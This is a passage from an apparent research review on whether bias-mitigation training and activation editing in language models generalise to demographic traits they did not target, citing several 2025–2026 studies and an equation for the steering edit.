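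Other training has affected traits beyond those it targeted, with mixed results. When Kumar and colleagues retrained reward models on answers with randomly chosen racial labels, the models also became less sensitive to gender labels, though the effect was smaller than when they trained on gender directly. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models on BBQ's gender questions and tested them on other traits. Overall accuracy rose for every trait. But on questions where the right answer was that nobody could tell, all three models became significantly worse about physical appearance, and Llama 3.1 8B also became worse about sexual orientation and disability. The training presumably didn't teach the models a general rule against guessing based on a person's identity. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) also found both good and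 bad effects on traits that the training hadn't targeted.

Groups missing from the training data may fare worst. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined the safety training data for Olmo 3, an open model, and found that examples arguing for the equal standing of disabled people were 40 per cent less common than those for racial groups. They think this gap helps explain the penalty for disability, although one model's data can't establish that.

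Training can also make a model miss references to race. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), later training nearly eliminated openly racist answers. But when the researchers asked a model to match "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant words, it gave "black" 91.4 per cent of the unpleasant words after the training, up from 64.1 per cent before it. The trained model seemed to interpret the two words as colours, so it didn't apply what it had learned about treating races fairly. When the prompt included names that suggested race, the share fell to 38.5 per cent.

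The best evidence of something broader than a word list comes from editing a model's internal activity instead of training it. Karvonen and Marks represented that activity as a vector $v$ and found a direction $u$ along which texts about Black and White people differed. They then moved every text to the midpoint $b$ between the two groups:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

They found the direction using simple texts with explicit signs of race, but the edit also reduced bias when the only clue was membership of a Howard or Georgetown alumni group, which no list of names would have contained. Racial differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting they tried. But the edit doesn't specify a norm about when race should matter, because it suppresses race in every request, including one about grants for Black business owners.

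Demir and colleagues' mixed training comes closer to teaching such a norm, because it includes both invariant and dependent requests. They suggest that their model learned to distinguish the two, but their evidence covers only Black and White, female and male, in requests much like those used in training. A good next test would be to rewrite both kinds of request for religion or disability and give them to the same model without further training.
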